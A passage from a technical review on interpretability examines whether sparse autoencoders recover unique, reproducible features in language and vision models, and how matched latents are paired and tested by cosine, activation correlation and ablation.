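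Perpendicular directions are weak evidence for the theory. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applied the same method, as used in follow-up work on Gemma-2B, to concepts that should not fit it. Words for joy were almost perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative cosine. The same pattern appeared with random categories that mixed words such as "toaster" and "penguin", and with a random, untrained output matrix. Multiplying by the inverse covariance spreads the output vectors evenly, and most pairs of evenly spread vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. This criticism doesn't account for the steering results, which involve particular words and not just angles.

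In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps carry concepts from one language to another. They rescaled each language's representations using the covariance of its output vectors and then aligned them with a rotation. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a fake covariance matrix with the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. Across 17 models and four language pairs, the real version beat a plain rotation in 50.3% of comparisons and the fake version in 51.0%. The particular directions that the causal inner product stretches and shrinks therefore made no detectable difference. The test compared languages within each model, so it is only indirect evidence about comparisons between models. Park and colleagues' theory also covers only the last layer and concepts that differ by a single output word, which leaves out properties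 such as truthfulness and the middle layers where researchers usually look for them.

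## Do sparse autoencoders find unique features?

Unlike a supervised probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't depend on a researcher's labels, and some researchers have hoped that its latents are the network's own features. For that to be true, the activations and the sparsity requirement would have to determine a single dictionary (the set of decoder directions). We can test this by keeping the network fixed and changing only the SAE. The activations then stay in the same coordinates, so any differences between dictionaries come from the SAE.

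### When sparse data determine the dictionary

Suppose every activation is a weighted sum of at most $k$ directions from a fixed dictionary of $m$ directions. If $k=1$, the activations lie on $m$ lines through the origin. Any other dictionary of $m$ directions that uses only one per activation must have one direction along each line, so it can differ only in the order, length and sign of its directions. If $k=2$, each activation lies on a plane through two of the directions. The plane through $d_1$ and $d_2$ meets the plane through $d_1$ and $d_3$ along the line of $d_1$, so with enough planes we can still recover every direction.

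Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved a uniqueness result for dictionaries with more directions than dimensions. Their proof assumed that any rival dictionary and its coefficients also met certain conditions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, removed those assumptions. They require only that the true dictionary meets the spark condition, which means it never gives the same activation for two different lists of $k$ coefficients. This holds if any $2k$ of its directions are linearly independent. If the data include $k+1$ random examples of every combination of $k$ directions, then any dictionary of the same size that reproduces them with $k$ active directions each is the true one up to order and scale.

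"Scale" includes negative factors here, because flipping the signs of both a direction and its coefficient leaves their product unchanged. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, which fixes the sign of each direction but also means that a property with positive and negative values needs two latents pointing in opposite directions. Most SAEs also keep their decoder directions at length 1, so only the order of the latents is arbitrary.

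These theorems show that uniqueness is possible, but they give little evidence that any particular SAE's features are unique. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at a time has more than $10^{180}$ possible combinations, while SAE training runs use perhaps $10^{10}$ tokens. The theorems only give a sufficient number of examples, though, and many fewer may be enough in practice. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extended the guarantee to noisy data, with an error in the recovered directions proportional to the noise. They also allowed the learned dictionary to be larger than the true one. But when $k$ is at least 2, each extra latent removes at least one true direction from the guarantee, and nobody knows how many true directions a language model has.

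The theorems also assume that training has found a dictionary that fits the data at the required sparsity. But SAE training can stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, and different seeds may lead to different local optima.

### Sparse axes and true axes

Even a unique dictionary may not contain the properties we care about. In the running example, Network A stores $a$ (question or statement) and $b$ (polite or impolite), and the activations are the corners of a square. These corners lie on two diagonal lines, so the theorem for $k=1$ applies. The unique dictionary consists of the two diagonals, which are the mixed units of Network B.

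An SAE that penalises the total size of its coefficients has the same preference. For the original axes, the total is $|a|+|b|=2$ for every input. If we rotate the axes by an angle $\theta$, it becomes

$$|a\cos\theta+b\sin\theta|+|b\cos\theta-a\sin\theta|=2\max(|\cos\theta|,|\sin\theta|),$$

which is smallest at 45 degrees, where it equals $\sqrt2$. With non-negative coefficients, the SAE needs four latents in either case. It could learn "question", "statement", "polite" and "impolite", with two active for each input. But it can lower the penalty by learning "polite question", "impolite question", "polite statement" and "impolite statement", with only one active at a time. A limit on the number of active latents favours the second set too.

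Independent component analysis, which maximizes independence rather than sparsity, would return $a$ and $b$ instead. Neither method can determine which axes the network uses.

Sparsity works better for properties that are usually absent. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are each 1 for a random 10% of inputs and 0 otherwise. The average total is now 0.2 for the original axes and about 0.27 after a rotation by 45 degrees, so the penalty is lower for the true properties. However, an SAE with a spare latent could use it for inputs that have both properties. This would reduce the total for those inputs from 2 to $\sqrt2$ and the average over all inputs to 0.194. The reduction in the average is small because such inputs are rare, but a large dictionary has many spare latents.

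### A recovery theorem for SAEs

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, adapted the uniqueness question to SAEs. They write the activations as $X=HV$, where the rows of $V$ are $n$ true features and each row of $H$ holds the non-negative coefficients for one input. Because $n$ is unknown, their definition of identifiability allows splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several latents that combine to give the original direction.

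They prove that the features are identifiable, up to a small error in direction, among all decompositions that meet the following conditions:

- Only a small, bounded number of features are active for any input.
- Each feature has a reasonably large average coefficient when it is active.
- No two features often occur together. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contain any particular other feature must be well below $1/\sqrt n$.
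- Different features point in nearly perpendicular directions.

The condition on co-occurrence is probably the hardest for a language model's features to meet. With 16,384 features, $1/\sqrt n$ is about 0.8%. A feature for Einstein would occur with a feature for scientists far more often than that, and nearly every feature in an English document occurs with whatever feature marks the text as English. In simulations with 256 features, where $1/\sqrt n$ is about 6%, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached that level.

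Related concepts can also violate the condition on directions, and real activations may not be an exact sum of a few features.

A second theorem by Chen and colleagues shows that training can find the features, which the classical results leave open. The theorem covers a simplified version of their own algorithm, not the SAEs that most researchers use. It assumes random feature directions, fixed biases and latents that don't influence one another during training. It also requires a very wide SAE. If each input has three equally strong features and each latent is active for 1% of inputs, the theorem requires roughly a million latents per feature, whereas three per feature were enough in their simulations. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents, since a latent that has learned a feature makes others less likely to learn it.

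### How much changes with the seed?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximise the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

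Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents by this rule. SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an average SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some had convincing explanations. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE fired on short groups of characters inside longer words, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.10. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might never have known that an SAE could learn the first latent.

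The seed can also affect comparisons between published SAEs. According to Paulo and Belrose, every SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so some of the similarity between them may come from the shared seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to measure how often each latent reappeared across runs. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. Stable latents, which reappeared in at least 95% of runs, made up 52% of the total, and unstable latents, which reappeared in at most 5%, made up 10%.

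When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell and then levelled off near 8%.

Although both headline figures describe the average overlap between two runs, the experiments behind them differ in several ways:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP in Llama 3 8B | residual stream of GPT-2 |
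| Latents per SAE | about 131,000 | 16,384 |
| What must match | encoder and decoder | decoder only |
| May two latents share a partner? | no | yes |
| Average overlap | 30% | 75% |

The rule about partners makes little difference, since both groups tried the alternative and got almost the same matches. The encoder requirement can matter a lot. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) applied both kinds of test to SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. In one setting, 48% of latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter test with the encoder requirement.

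Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap in larger SAEs and in SAEs with more active latents. So the two figures don't show that Llama's features are less reproducible than GPT-2's.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is also lenient, because it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. In the running example, the "polite question" latent has a cosine of 0.707 with the "question" latent, so the decoder rule would count them as the same feature. Counting matches can therefore miss the ambiguity that sparsity creates.

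### Are the unstable latents just noise?

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many unstable latents are different choices of axes for the same region of activation space. As evidence, they found the main directions of variation among the unstable latents' decoder directions in each run. One run's main directions described another run's decoder directions nearly as well as the other run's own main directions did, even though individual latents rarely matched.

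The shared region is large, however, so reproducing it is a much weaker result than reproducing a feature. Its effective dimension was 59% to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 dimensions, so the unstable latents would spread over more than 450 of them. Some of the difference may arise because there were about five times as many stable latents, and a larger set of directions tends to fill a space more evenly.

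They tested the mechanism on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, while latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

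The classical theorems help explain this result. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the 20 features violate the spark condition, and many combinations of them give the same sum. But the SAEs' freedom to choose different axes within the plane can't fully explain the result. If each SAE had put four evenly spaced latents in the plane, every direction in it would be within 45 degrees of one of them and would count as a match. The SAEs must have put fewer latents there or mixed them with directions outside the plane. Gerasimov and colleagues say the experiment demonstrates one possible cause of instability but doesn't prove that this cause explains every unstable latent in a real model.

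The control was a set of SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cosine thresholds, the share of stable latents was far lower than for the trained network, and most latents were unstable. Automatic explanations of the latents could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a latent reflects something the network has learned. Stability distinguished the trained network from the random one much more clearly than explanation scores did.

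The strongest reply to worries about seeds is that unstable latents, those that change between seeds, may not matter much. Gerasimov and colleagues removed a number of stable latents from the SAE's reconstruction and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%). Removing the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions when the researchers fed the result back into the model. Removing the stable ones did much more damage. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Explanations of stable latents more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings.

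This is reassuring for someone who wants a general account of what a layer represents, but less so for an auditor looking for a rare behaviour. A latent that fires on very few tokens will have little effect on average performance, even if it matters greatly when it fires. The comparison also leaves out the roughly 38% of latents that were neither stable nor unstable by this definition.

### Concepts with more than one dimension

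Some concepts have no natural set of separate directions to find. The days of the week, for example, lie roughly on a circle in the activations of some language models. Suppose a concept such as hue forms a circle around the origin of a plane, with its values evenly spread. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point using at most two at a time. Rotating all three by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction quality nor the average penalty, so the objective does not favor one set over another. If the rotation is 60 degrees, no new latent has a cosine above 0.5 with an old one, and comparing individual latents would find no match.

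Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study how SAEs handle such curved shapes, which they call manifolds. They call it capture when an SAE uses one small group of latents for the whole shape, as in the example, and shattering when each latent covers its own stretch of the shape, so that one fires for reds and another for greens. In dilution, which falls between the two, many overlapping latents respond to the same values and none has a clear role.

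Under three conditions, an ideal encoder provably captures a concept by using the same group of latents for all of it. For a concept that occupies $k$ dimensions, some $k$ latents must span those dimensions, no two dictionary directions may have a cosine as large as $1/(2k-1)$, and the reconstruction error must be small. The theorem does not determine which directions the latents take within the subspace they span, and a trained encoder may fall short of the ideal.

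Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs trained on synthetic data with known shapes captured those shapes only at intermediate sparsity. The SAEs shattered the shapes when too few latents were active and diluted them when too many were. SAEs trained on real models showed a mix of these behaviours.

Bhalla and colleagues conclude that different seeds may give different but equally valid descriptions of the same geometry. This fits the reproducible subspaces in GPT-2, but it can't explain every mismatch, since the Supreme Court latent and its partner seem to be about unrelated things. To show that two such latents are alternative descriptions of one concept, a researcher would have to identify the groups they belong to and show that the groups match. Bhalla and colleagues began finding such groups by looking for latents that fire together, or avoid firing together, more often than expected by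 chance. On the synthetic data, this recovered the original shapes without labels.

### Dictionary size changes the answer too

An SAE can be highly reproducible and still not give the only reasonable set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents and an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but dictionaries of different sizes differed much more.

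Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Stitching two networks requires a map between their coordinate systems, but this method doesn't, because both SAEs describe the same activations. Some latents reduced the error, which means that they carried information the smaller SAE had missed. Others increased it, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and adding them duplicated it. Leask and colleagues could instead use these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

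A small SAE learns an incomplete dictionary of features. In one comparison, 657 of the 1,536 latents in a larger SAE had no close match in an SAE with 768 latents. One of these unmatched latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

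A larger dictionary has the opposite problem, since its latents may be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and represent a blue square with two. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. The sparsity penalty is lower for the second solution even though colour and shape vary independently, just as it is lower for "polite question" in the running example.

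To look for such combinations in GPT-2, they trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, on the decoder directions of a first SAE with 49,152. The second SAE used about four latents to describe each direction. The parts it found for the Einstein latent included science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital E. When a language model was given the parts of a latent and five possible descriptions of the whole, it chose the right one 73% of the time.

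These parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest may include information specific to Einstein, so the experiment doesn't prove that the parts fully account for the latent. But the parts resembled the latents of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2, which supports the idea that latents in large dictionaries often combine features that small dictionaries represent separately.

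Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the SAE size that works best for the task. In comparisons between networks, two SAEs of different sizes can therefore learn different features even when the networks are identical.

### Can training make SAEs more consistent?

The choice of SAE has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues trained several types on the same GPT-2 layer, all with 16,384 latents. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

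| Type of SAE | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |

TopK keeps only a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each token, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each latent. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. At about 60 active latents, stability rises as explained variance falls. The L1 version has almost no unstable latents, but it leaves about 55% more variance unexplained than TopK. This difference also helps explain why Leask and colleagues found 94% agreement, while Paulo and Belrose, whose main experiments used TopK, found much less.

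Other methods restrict the dictionary directly. Gerasimov and colleagues describe archetypal SAEs as tying each decoder direction to typical examples from the data. Ordered SAEs require the first few latents to reconstruct the activations as well as they can, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, so the latents are no longer interchangeable. Such restrictions can't lower the minimum reconstruction error at a given size and sparsity, and they may raise it. In practice, any increase in error could still be small, because ordinary training may not reach the minimum.

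Jedryszek and Crook tried a simpler method, a small L2 penalty on the SAE's weights. On Pythia-70M, it raised the share of latents that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder test from under 2% to about 35%. But the share counts only latents that survive training, and the penalty killed most of them. With 40 active latents per token, 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived. The number of shared latents therefore grew much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. They suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might do as well, but they didn't test this.

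Greater consistency doesn't always reduce reconstruction quality. Chen and colleagues divide the latents into groups and adjust their biases so that each group fires at a chosen frequency. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this method gave more consistent latents than TopK at a similar reconstruction error.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used the most reproducible ones to initialize a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. This method requires training all the source SAEs first. The further training also made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that unstable directions can be useful for reconstruction.

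None of these methods can show that the features are the right ones. In the running example, an L1 penalty would favour "polite question" over "question" whatever the seed, so SAEs trained from different seeds could learn identical features and still have no separate latent for $a$.

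## How should individual features be paired, and how can a pairing be tested?

The counts of shared latents in the previous section all depended on a pairing. To pair latents, a researcher scores the similarity of every latent in one dictionary to every latent in the other, then uses a rule to choose pairs from the scores. Both steps affect the count, and two latents with a high score may still do different things.

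### From a table of scores to a set of pairs

Suppose two SAEs have three latents each, with these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | G1 | G2 | G3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| F2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| F3 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The simplest rule pairs each F latent with its best match among the G latents. This pairs both F1 and F2 with G1 and leaves G2 unpaired. If we start from the G latents instead, the rule pairs both G1 and G2 with F1.

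One-to-one assignment gives each latent only one partner and finds the pairing with the highest total score. The best of the six possible pairings here is F1–G2, F2–G1 and F3–G3, which totals 2.25. It doesn't use F1's best match because the change lowers F1's score by only 0.10 and raises F2's by 0.55. Trying every pairing is impossible for thousands of latents, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one efficiently.

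*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) describes two other rules. Mutual matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. Greedy matching takes the highest score in the table, removes both latents and repeats. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, also use exclusive matching, which counts a pair above a threshold only if neither latent has another candidate above it. On the same table, the rules give different answers:

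| Rule | Pairs | Average cosine | Pairs above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best match for each F | F1–G1, F2–G1, F3–G3 | 0.78 | 2 |
| One-to-one (Hungarian) | F1–G2, F2–G1, F3–G3 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Mutual | F1–G1, F3–G3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Greedy | F1–G1, F3–G3, F2–G2 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Exclusive, threshold 0.7 | none | – | 0 |

Real dictionaries seem to be less ambiguous. The first two rules gave Paulo and Belrose almost the same matches. When Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents had a one-to-one match above 0.7, and 25% to 57% had an exclusive match above 0.7.

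Best matching has a further problem when the dictionaries or layers differ in size, because a larger one offers more candidates. *Soft Matching Distance* gives the example of networks X and Y, which have three units each and nothing in common, and a network Z, whose six units are copies of all of X's and Y's. X and Y score 0 with each other, but best matching gives each of them a perfect score with Z, which could wrongly suggest that X and Y are alike.

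Soft matching avoids this by treating the problem as one of moving goods between warehouses. Each of the $N_x$ units in the first network holds $1/N_x$ of the goods, and each of the $N_y$ units in the second must receive $1/N_y$. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between unit $i$ and unit $j$, and $P_{ij}$ is the amount sent from one to the other, the score is

$$\max_P\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\,s_{ij}.$$

Each of X's units holds a third of the mass, but its copy in Z has room for only a sixth. The other sixth must go to an unrelated unit, so the score is 0.5. When the networks are the same size, splitting the mass doesn't help, and soft matching gives the same pairs as one-to-one assignment. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends soft matching to layers as well as units.

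### What the first unit comparisons found

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, compared best matching with one-to-one assignment. They trained an image classifier based on AlexNet from four different seeds and correlated the units of each layer over a large set of photographs. Many units in the first layer had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 92% in the fourth layer and fell to 75% in the fifth.

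Where the two rules disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of units for the same subspace. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, one-to-one assignment must pair the sixth unit with one that is almost unrelated.

They therefore also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. An average of 4.7 units was enough in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Clustering these weights produced small groups, such as four units in one network that together corresponded to four in the other. The predictions were poor in the third to fifth layers, even without the penalty, so the method could not show whether the units there formed similar groups or were specific to one network.

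### Directions, activations and effects

Decoder directions are the easiest to compare because it requires no data. But their cosine similarities are meaningful only if both dictionaries use the same coordinates, as two SAEs trained on the same layer do. Comparing directions between networks requires aligning the two spaces first.

Comparing activations avoids this requirement. We run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the activations of each latent in one network with those of each latent in the other. The networks can have different widths and architectures, but the result depends on the inputs. The last option, altering each feature and comparing the effects on the output, takes the most computation.

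Pairing latents by direction and pairing them by activation can produce different matches, because the encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it adds. Peng and colleagues measured the share of latents in an SAE of size 4,096 that had a match in every larger SAE they trained. For one embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector, the share was 73% by direction and 60% by activation. For another, it was 69% and 66%. The choice may matter less for comparing training methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) paired the latents of SAEs for an image model by decoder cosine and then by their activations on 50,000 images, and the training methods ranked in the same order of consistency both times.

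**The sign of the cosine matters.** Some studies match latents by its absolute value. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) does so to allow for arbitrary signs, and Jedryszek and Crook do the same. This convention comes from independent component analysis, which can't determine signs. It also suits the synthetic data in *Position*, whose true coefficients can be negative.

In an SAE with non-negative coefficients, however, two latents with a cosine of −1 push the activations in opposite directions. Suppose two SAEs trained on Network A, from the running example, both learn the latents "question", "statement", "polite" and "impolite". "Question" points along $(1,0)$ and "statement" along $(-1,0)$, so their absolute cosine is 1. By this measure, pairing one SAE's "question" with the other's "statement" would score as well as the correct pairing. Peng and colleagues keep the sign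 for SAE directions and use absolute values only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary.

### How high a cosine chance can produce

The cosine between a fixed vector and a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. If we choose the axes so that the fixed vector lies along the first one, the cosine is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of the random vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages $1/d$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution of the cosine and shows that a normal distribution approximates it closely. In 768 dimensions, 99.7% of random pairs have cosines between −0.108 and 0.108.

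Matching selects the best of many candidates, which raises the chance level. The probability that one random cosine exceeds $t$ is roughly $e^{-dt^2/2}$, so among $m$ candidates we expect about $m\,e^{-dt^2/2}$ to exceed it. This number falls to 1 when

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}}.$$

For 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the approximation gives a best cosine of about 0.18, which is slightly too high; the average is closer to 0.16. The highest cosine in the whole 4,096 by 4,096 table is higher, about 0.25, because there are $m^2$ candidates. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) works out the theory of such extremes.

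| Candidates | Dimensions | Standard deviation for one pair | Best match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 512 | 0.044 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.14 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.036 | 0.16 |
| 131,072 | 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

The usual threshold of 0.7 is far above all these levels, so random directions would almost never pass it. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a matched cosine of 0.895 between the random starting directions of an SAE with 2,048 latents and its final directions in 768 dimensions. The paper's explanation that training moves each direction very little is more plausible than its other explanation, that two large sets of random directions are easy to pair, because the formula gives a matched cosine of only about 0.14 for such sets.

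Two SAEs that start with the same directions can match simply because those directions moved little during training. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found this problem in the published tests of archetypal SAEs, where the dictionaries had seemed unusually stable. Every run in those tests began with the same decoder directions, taken from the centres of clusters in the activations. When Brzozowski and Chung started each run from different random directions, archetypal SAEs became similar to each other more slowly than ordinary ones did. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart (1 minus the cosine) was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary ones.

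Directions learned from real activations can also have a higher chance level than random ones. In Pythia-160M, the activations lie off to one side of the origin, so their cluster centres point in broadly similar directions. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average cosine of 0.36 between different centres, which fell to 0.002 when they subtracted the mean activation first. Researchers should therefore estimate the chance level from directions with the same mean and spread as the learned ones.

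Matching features by their activations can also produce correlations by chance. For dense, unrelated activations on $n$ inputs, the best correlation among $m$ candidates is about $\sqrt{2\ln m/n}$, or 0.14 for 1,000 inputs and 16,384 latents. Chance correlations can be much higher for latents that rarely fire. If a latent and 16,384 unrelated candidates each fire on only one of 1,000 inputs, about 16 candidates will fire on the same input as the latent and have a correlation of 1 with it. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) chooses partners on one set of inputs and measures their correlation on another, which prevents such coincidences from raising the final score.

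### Removing a feature and its match

A cosine far above chance doesn't show that two latents do the same thing in the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched latents do the same thing by removing each one separately and comparing how the network's output changed. The test used two image encoders, DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and SigLIP, which was trained to match images with text. Both represent an image as a list of vectors called tokens, most of which correspond to small patches of the image.

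In each of three settings, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds on one layer and matched their latents with the Hungarian algorithm, using decoder cosines. Sampling 128 latents per SAE and taking each one's match in the other four gave 2,560 pairs. To remove a latent, Li subtracted what it added to every token and ran the remaining layers. If $\delta$ is the resulting change in the output tokens and $\delta'$ is the change from removing the match, the output error is

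$$\epsilon=\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2},$$

where both sums run over 500 images that Li had not used to train the SAEs. A pair passes if $\epsilon\le0.25$, which means that the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change. A match that changes the output in exactly the right direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

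The table also shows how many pairs had both a decoder cosine and an encoder cosine above 0.7, which is close to the rule that Paulo and Belrose used:

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 (12%) | 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 |

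Every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7, so in these settings the cosine rule missed no working match. But 41% of the pairs it accepted in the first setting failed the test, as did 21% in the second and 11% in the third.

Li's controls show that the test is hard to pass. No pair passed when Li replaced the second SAE with one whose decoder directions stayed random throughout training (3,200 pairs per setting). None of 4,608 pairs passed when Li kept the trained SAEs but shuffled the matches among the sampled latents. When Li trained the second SAE on random tokens with the same covariance as the real ones, one of 2,560 pairs passed for DINOv2 layer 11 and none for SigLIP. Li also copied the SAEs, keeping the decoder directions in place but moving the encoder rows to other latents. No pair passed, even though each latent's decoder cosine with its copy was exactly 1.

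The differences between settings are harder to interpret. The SAEs for DINOv2 layer 6 had 552 active latents per token on average, compared with 76 for layer 11, and those for layer 11 had half as many latents in total. The low pass rate may therefore reflect the SAEs as much as the layer. The pass rate also depends on the limit, which was set at 0.25. In the first setting, 7.5% of pairs passed at a limit of 0.1 and 16% at 0.5. The experiment compares SAEs trained on the same encoder, so it doesn't show how often features match between two networks.

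### A cheaper test at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every pair is slow, so Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer where the SAEs were trained. On a given token, the first latent adds $z\,d$ and its match adds $z'd'$, where $z$ and $z'$ are the coefficients and $d$ and $d'$ are decoder directions of length 1. Let $c=d^\top d'$ be the decoder cosine. Summing the squared difference over all tokens gives

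$$\sum\lVert z'd'-z\,d\rVert^2=\sum z'^2+\sum z^2-2c\sum zz'.$$

Now divide by $\sum z^2$. Let $r$ be the ratio of the norms of the two lists of coefficients, $\sqrt{\sum z'^2/\sum z^2}$, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between the lists. The result is the layer error,

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

A pair's layer error is small only if the two latents point in nearly the same direction, fire on the same tokens and fire about equally strongly. For example, a pair with a decoder cosine of 0.95, a coefficient cosine of 0.8 and equal norms has a layer error of $1+1-2(0.95)(0.8)=0.48$, well above the limit of 0.25. Even if the directions were identical, the error would be 0.40.

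Rescaling the match can reduce the error only a little. The error is lowest at $r=c\rho$, where it equals $1-c^2\rho^2$, so a pair can meet the limit only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. With a decoder cosine of 0.7, the layer error is at least 0.51 even if the activations match perfectly. By this standard, the usual threshold is much too lenient for replacing one latent with another.

One rule predicts that a pair will pass whenever its layer error is at most 0.25. This layer rule was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, while a rule based on decoder and encoder cosines, with thresholds fitted to a separate setting, was wrong for 57 to 86. Li devised the layer rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer mistakes than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of latents. For DINOv2 layer 6, the layer rule added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared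 with 1.08 seconds for running the later layers.

The layer error can't fully replace the output test, because later layers may amplify a small difference or shrink a large one. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 but an output error of 0.451 on images that Li had not used before. Someone who used only the layer error to save compute would have wrongly treated the two latents as interchangeable.

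### Inputs that leave the match open

A pairing based on activations can be ambiguous even with unlimited data. Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, proved a result of this kind for a related problem, in which the researcher does not know which input in one system corresponds to which in the other and has to work it out from distances alone. If $D$ and $D'$ hold the distances between inputs in the two systems, the method looks for the relabelling $\pi$ that minimises

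$$\sum_{ij}\left(D_{ij}-D'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)^2.$$

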